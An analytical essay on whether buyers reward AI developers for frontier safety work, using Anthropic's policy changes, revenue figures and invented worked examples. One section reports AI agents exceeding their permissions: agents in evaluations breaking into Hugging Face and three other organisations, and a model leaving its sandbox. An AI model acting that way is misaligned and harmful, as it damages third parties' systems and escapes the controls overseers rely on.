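Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Amazon conference in June 2024 that the company worked hard to make its models safe, secure and reliable, and that "we don't see that as being in conflict with having the best model". CIO Dive described this as a pitch to enterprise and public-sector customers. Time's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic* presented the company as betting that safety could be a winning strategy. According to the profile, Amodei had worried while at OpenAI that market incentives could undermine safety.

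By the end of 2025 Amodei was more confident about those incentives. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes him as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability" and that the company had found "synergies" between its safety research and what large customers want. He also thinks selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, because consumer companies tend to make money from attention, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive.

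His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, gave a fuller version at a WIRED event that December. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said, according to *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker's crash-test studies, which can help sell a car if they show that the maker fixed a problem. She asked why a company would choose a competitor that scores lower if it knows one model produces fewer falsehoods and less harmful content.

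The argument supports leaving frontier safety work voluntary only if all of the following are true:

- Buyers can see how much safety work a developer does.
- They understand it well enough to compare developers.
- They gain something from it.
- They change suppliers over it often enough for developers to notice.
- The reward reaches frontier safety work, and not only reliability and data protection.

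### Seeing and understanding safety work

Buyers can see a good deal of what developers publish, but that is a rough guide to how much safety work they do. Even the Future of Life Institute can't always tell whether a developer is doing little safety work or just not disclosing it.

When buyers can't see quality, careful suppliers may have to leave the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carefully tested model costs $120 per user to supply and a carelessly tested one costs $90. Buyers would pay up to $130 for the first and $100 for the second. If they could tell the two apart, both developers could make a profit. If they can't, and think they are equally likely to get either one, they will pay at most $115, the average of the two values. The careful developer then loses at least $5 per user and has to cut its testing or leave the market, even though buyers would have paid for the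 testing if they could see it.

A developer can try to solve this with a signal, meaning an action that a careless rival would have too much to lose by copying. A system card is a fairly weak signal, because any developer can write one and decide what goes in it. Letting outside experts test a model before release is a stronger signal, because a careless developer has more to fear from what they find.

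Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to remove those restrictions. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk, as TechTarget reported. A customer could reasonably infer that Anthropic will lose money to keep some of its promises. But the dispute was about what the military may do with Claude, so a customer can learn little from it about how well Anthropic tests whether its models could help people build weapons. Three days before Trump's order, the company had also dropped its promise not to train more capable models without proven safety measures.

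Buyers can also struggle to understand safety information, as American city staff and participants in techUK's workshop reported. Crash tests, which Daniela Amodei used as an analogy, work for cars partly because they have a fixed speed and a score that anyone can compare. System cards have no comparable standard, and developers often run different tests.

Buyers may still form a roughly correct impression of developers' safety without reading anything. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support this view. This is the best evidence that buyers reward safety, because real customers asked for a particular supplier.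 However, it comes second-hand from a business partner of Anthropic, and "secure" may have meant that Claude was hard to jailbreak, that it kept data private, or both.

Disclosure could also mislead buyers, because a developer that publishes pages about biological weapons may seem more dangerous than a rival that publishes none. Fortune (2026) argued that Anthropic should learn from the airlines, which had found that talking about safety made passengers think of danger. An aviation security expert quoted in the article said the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988.

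Corporate buyers are probably harder to frighten than airline passengers. Large banks rushed to try Mythos Preview after hearing how dangerous it could be. The history of airlines also suggests that an industry can stop advertising safety and still work on it if regulators require it to.

### What the buyer gets for its money

A bank has to buy a model to benefit from its resistance to prompt injection, so the bank has a reason to pay more for a resistant model. Claude's biological safeguards protect everyone, including banks that use ChatGPT, so they give a bank no selfish reason to become Anthropic's customer.

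A safeguard can be worth far more to the public than to the customers who would pay for it. In another invented example, a developer with 10,000 business customers considers a safeguard that would cost $20 million a year, or $2,000 per customer. It would prevent expected harm of $100 million a year, five times its cost. But if only 1% of that harm would fall on the customers, they would save an average of $100 each. None of them would pay $2,000 for that, and they would get the $100 benefit anyway if someone else paid.

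Customers might have other reasons to care. Some managers would pay a little more to a company they consider responsible, as some shoppers do for fair-trade coffee. A buyer also depends on its supplier staying in business. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If such damages put Anthropic out of business, a company that had built its customer service on Claude would have to rebuild it on another model, perhaps at short notice. This gives buyers a stake in preventing catastrophes, but it is small compared with the harm to the public, and they can reduce it cheaply by keeping a second supplier ready.

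Safety measures can also make a product worse for customers. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists one such measure, the data retention that comes with Fable, among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. If he is right, some buyers responded to a safety measure by spending less.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

Loss of control was a remote concern for most companies until July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to METR, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

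These incidents gave companies new reason to worry that another organisation's agents might break into their systems, and that their own agents might break into someone else's. Choosing an AI supplier carefully does little about the first risk, because the attacking agents belong to somebody else. The second risk depends on the supplier. If a retailer's purchasing agent breaks into a wholesaler's database, the wholesaler will probably blame the retailer. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic's filing warns that models could act against a user's intentions by gaining access to third-party systems.

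So one part of frontier safety, a model's tendency to exceed its permissions, has become a normal concern for anyone who deploys agents. System cards include relevant results, such as the share of tests in which Mythos 5.2 left its sandbox. Buyers could object that the incidents happened during developers' own evaluations, some of which push models to attack, and that an agent handling invoices would rarely face such conditions. That is a fair reason to worry less, but the retailer would still want to know how often an agent with ordinary instructions exceeds its permissions.

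The published reactions come mostly from people who advise customers. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick recommended that companies add their own controls around AI and include an independent assessment when they buy from third parties. She also suggested that they ask whether they need frontier models for everything. The article doesn't name a customer that left OpenAI or Anthropic.

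Customers sometimes leave a supplier publicly, as several of Delve's did. But Delve's customers could move to competitors that faced no similar allegations. A customer that left OpenAI for Anthropic would have gone to another developer whose models had broken into outside organisations. A worried company might have done better to keep its supplier and restrict what its agents could access. That would count as changing a decision, but it would barely affect either developer's revenue.

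### Reasons companies give for switching

The headline of Kahn's article credits safety with helping Anthropic win over big business. The article gives reasons why five companies decided to use Claude or work more closely with Anthropic.

| Company | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Figma | Quality of the code Claude writes |
| IBM | Ability to work with its own libraries of code, including old languages such as COBOL |
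| Novo Nordisk | Clinical trial reports in 10 to 15 minutes instead of 12 to 15 weeks |
| Microsoft | Better handling of spreadsheets and presentations |
| Salesforce | Customers who felt Claude was more secure |

Four of the five reasons are about performance, and Kahn writes that Claude has been winning business customers largely because it is better at tasks they care about. Five companies in one magazine article are a small and unrepresentative sample, and companies may find it easier to praise a model's code than to discuss their own fears in public. Even so, an article about safety as a selling point was a natural place for examples of buyers motivated by safety, and Salesforce is the only one.

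Price may matter more than either. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) reported a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". The five demands in Sweeney's advice to buyers in Newsweek also include price caps and the ability to move elsewhere.

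Customers who want to switch AI developers may find it difficult. Bret Greenstein of West Monroe told TechTarget that a company can change the model behind its own software fairly easily, but that tools such as Claude Code are much harder to replace because employees become attached to them. A safety failure would therefore have to be serious to outweigh the cost of retraining thousands of people.

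### Whether the reward reaches frontier safety work

Anthropic's executives say that Claude's reliability as a business tool is essentially inseparable from the company's safety work. Kate Jensen, who heads its operations in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. Buyers clearly reward this kind of safety, because they want an assistant that follows instructions.

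The two kinds of work do overlap. Training a model to follow human intentions makes it more useful at work and may make it less likely to pursue unintended goals. Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, can block both instructions for making a bioweapon and attempts to extract a company's secrets. A developer that improves these methods for paying customers will also improve frontier safety to some extent.

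However, much frontier safety work has no such overlap. A developer can build a very reliable office assistant without testing whether it helps people make novel weapons, and a reliable assistant is also more useful to a criminal who gets past its safeguards. When a developer stops a deployment because tests go badly, most customers are worse off because they have to wait for the product.

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 fits this pattern. The company dropped a commitment that could have delayed its products but kept the reliability and security that its customers value. In a rationale quoted by TechTarget, it argued that keeping the commitment would let the least careful companies set the industry's pace and leave careful ones unable to do useful safety research. A developer whose customers rewarded restraint would have less to fear from careless rivals, so the argument implies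 that Anthropic did not expect customers to make up for what it would lose by pausing.

A developer can still spend revenue on frontier safety work that its customers don't care about. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It could, for example, use some of the money it makes from coding agents to fund biological safeguards. The company's leaders would decide how much to spend, and another developer with the same customers could spend nothing.

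### A worked example

Even if some buyers read system cards, this may shift little spending. In an example with invented figures, a developer's card reveals a serious weakness in a model, and 10,000 companies are considering buying that model or a rival at $200,000 a contract.

| Stage | Share of the previous row | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective buyers | | 10,000 |
| Open the card | 5% | 500 |
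| Understand it | Half | 250 |
| Change supplier because of it | A tenth | 25 |

The 25 companies move $5 million in contracts. All 10,000 buyers together spend $2 billion, so the card has affected 0.25% of the market. If fixing the weakness would cost the developer $10 million, the developer would lose less money by not fixing it.

A cloud platform that serves 3,000 of these companies could have a much larger effect. If a tenth of its customers would have bought the model and the platform excludes it, the developer loses 300 contracts worth $60 million. That is 12 times as much as the card's readers moved, and it makes fixing the weakness well worth $10 million. Readers alone would have the same effect only if 60% of all prospective buyers opened the card, with the other shares unchanged.

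Both totals could easily be too high. Some of the 25 readers may prefer weaker safeguards, such as a biology company whose requests keep getting blocked. If 15 of them leave the developer and the other 10 come to it for its weaker safeguards, the developer loses a net $1 million. Some of the platform's 300 customers may buy the excluded model directly from its developer. If a third of them do, the platform moves $40 million instead of $60 million.

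The platform loses very little by excluding a model if its customers choose another model that it hosts. It would be more reluctant to exclude a model that customers can't easily replace, which is likely to be among the most capable and therefore among the most important for frontier safety.

### Anthropic's sales after it weakened its policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic publicly weakened its main safety commitment. This looks like a natural test of whether buyers reward safety work. If many customers had chosen Anthropic for that commitment, some should have left or bought less.

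Anthropic's business grew instead. In April it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to figures Axios cites from Ramp, which provides company payment cards. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each generated at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from more than 950. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Together, the figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

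The policy change didn't cause anything like a collapse in Anthropic's revenue, but it could have cost the company a substantial amount. If Anthropic lost 5% of its second-quarter sales because of the change, revenue would otherwise have been about $12.2 billion, and no outsider could have predicted that figure precisely enough to detect the loss.

The Pentagon dispute makes the test much harder to interpret, because it began to dominate the news three days later and could have raised or lowered Anthropic's sales. Jerry Shu, co-founder of Daylit, told TechTarget that the dispute let enterprises choose models "aligned with their own values", so some customers may have come to Anthropic because it stood up to the government. Others, especially government contractors, had reason to stop using Claude whatever they thought of its safety.

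Revenue also reflects the decisions of a few large customers. Two enterprise clients account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If those two are about the same size and one doubles its spending, total revenue rises by about 10%, even if every other customer is unhappy. The article also quotes Anthropic's filing on how people who like Claude persuade their employers to adopt it. These people may have heard of the policy change, but they probably judged Claude by how well it did their work.

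Growth among existing customers also hides departures. The filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that for every $100 customers spent a year earlier, the same group, including any who had since left, now spent about $900. If customers responsible for a tenth of the earlier spending had left, the rest would have needed to increase their spending tenfold rather than ninefold to produce the same figure.

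Many of the comments on the policy change came from people who advise chief information officers. Kate O'Neill, founder of the consultancy KO Insights, told TechTarget that values would come under pressure from politics and competition once AI became strategically important, and that companies should plan for this. Dion Hinchliffe of Futurum Research recommended that companies set up their own guardrails, audits and monitoring, separate from any supplier's policy. A company that follows this sensible advice will have less reason to pay for a developer's promises, since it does not rely on them.

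A week before the change, Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (2026) covered Amodei's difficulty balancing safety with commercial pressure. That would have been less difficult if customers had been paying generously for frontier safety.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In the second week of July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in what became the year's most notorious AI incident. Any immediate reaction from customers should have appeared in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter.

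He gives ordinary commercial reasons for this. Customers disliked several of Anthropic's recent models, and OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was impressive. A better product may have hidden a loss of trust, and customers with annual contracts couldn't have left by the end of September. Anthropic's own disclosures at the end of July also make the comparison between the two developers less useful, because cautious customers had reason to worry about both.

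### Missing cards and good grades

Sales of a model released without a timely system card would provide a cleaner test, if anyone published them. For example, a researcher could compare sales of Grok 4, which had no card at its release, with those of a similar model that had one. But low sales on Microsoft's platform would at first mostly reflect the restricted preview there, and low sales elsewhere could reflect the Grok chatbot's pro-Hitler posts. High sales would be weak evidence that buyers don't value cards, since customers may not have known that one was missing.

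The match between AI developers' safety grades and their market shares is weak evidence that buyers reward safety. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades put the three companies in the same order that winter. But with only three companies, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. OpenAI also disputes Menlo's figures.

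Even if the match isn't chance, something else may explain both lists. Anthropic was strong in coding, and Amazon, the largest cloud provider, had built Claude into its platform. A successful developer can also afford more safety staff, so sales could lead to better grades. Changes over time are more informative, and they don't suggest that grades drive sales. Anthropic's score barely changed between the winter and summer editions, but its revenue, by the figures above, more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second.

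### An experiment with model cards

All of these tests are hard to interpret because customers had many other things to react to at the time. *What's documented in AI?* describes an experiment that partly avoids this problem, though it involved free models in 2022. Many popular models on Hugging Face had no card or only a very short one. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 of them, each about 600 words long and taking about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after they added the cards, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group.

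The comparison with the control group matters because downloads rise and fall for reasons unrelated to documentation. The researchers estimated the effect as follows:

effect of a card = (change in downloads for models with new cards) − (change in downloads for control models)

The researchers added the cards in two batches a week apart. In the first batch, of 26 models, average downloads rose by 2.2%, but downloads of the control models rose by 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, average downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the control models didn't change significantly.

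*What's documented in AI?* suggests that US Thanksgiving, which fell in the three weeks after the first batch, may have hidden an effect in that batch. That is possible, but the control models went through the same holiday. There were so few models that one or two becoming popular for other reasons could explain much of the rise in the second batch. The researchers call for larger studies.

Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence that buyers reward safety work. The new cards explained what a model was for and how to use it, and a developer choosing between two free models would prefer the one with instructions. The cards' sections on limitations may have had no effect, or even put some people off. A stronger experiment would give some buyers a card with the safety results and others the same card without them, then record which model they bought and at what price.

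### Other ways safety work can pay

Employees, as well as customers, can reward a developer for safety work. Anthropic's president says the company's commitment to safety helps it keep staff, because they feel it means what it says about its mission. This may matter a good deal, since a few strong researchers can make a large difference to a model. But staff who join for safety may also leave over it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after warning that companies were rushing towards a technology that could kill everyone.

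A developer's reputation helps it with investors and governments as well as staff, but losing it can hurt all of these relationships at once. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. His warnings about AI have won some admirers but have also antagonised senior officials in the Trump administration.

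Regulation could make safety work more reliably profitable. If a law requires independent safety assessments, a developer that already allows them can comply at little extra cost, while a careless rival has to catch up. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of exaggerating dangers to get rules that suited it. But a developer can sincerely want a rule that also benefits it, and the public may benefit too if the rule is good. OpenAI has since supported California bills that include a framework for independent assessments, so Anthropic is no longer alone in asking for such rules.

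Developers' most direct financial reason to work on safety is to avoid incidents, which could lead to lawsuits, lost customers or the withdrawal of a model. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, which suggests it will accept some cost to reduce such risks. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident would cost the public $10 trillion and the developer is worth $2 trillion, its shareholders have reason to insure against only the first $2 trillion of damage. Anthropic has told its shareholders that it may not be able to buy such insurance.
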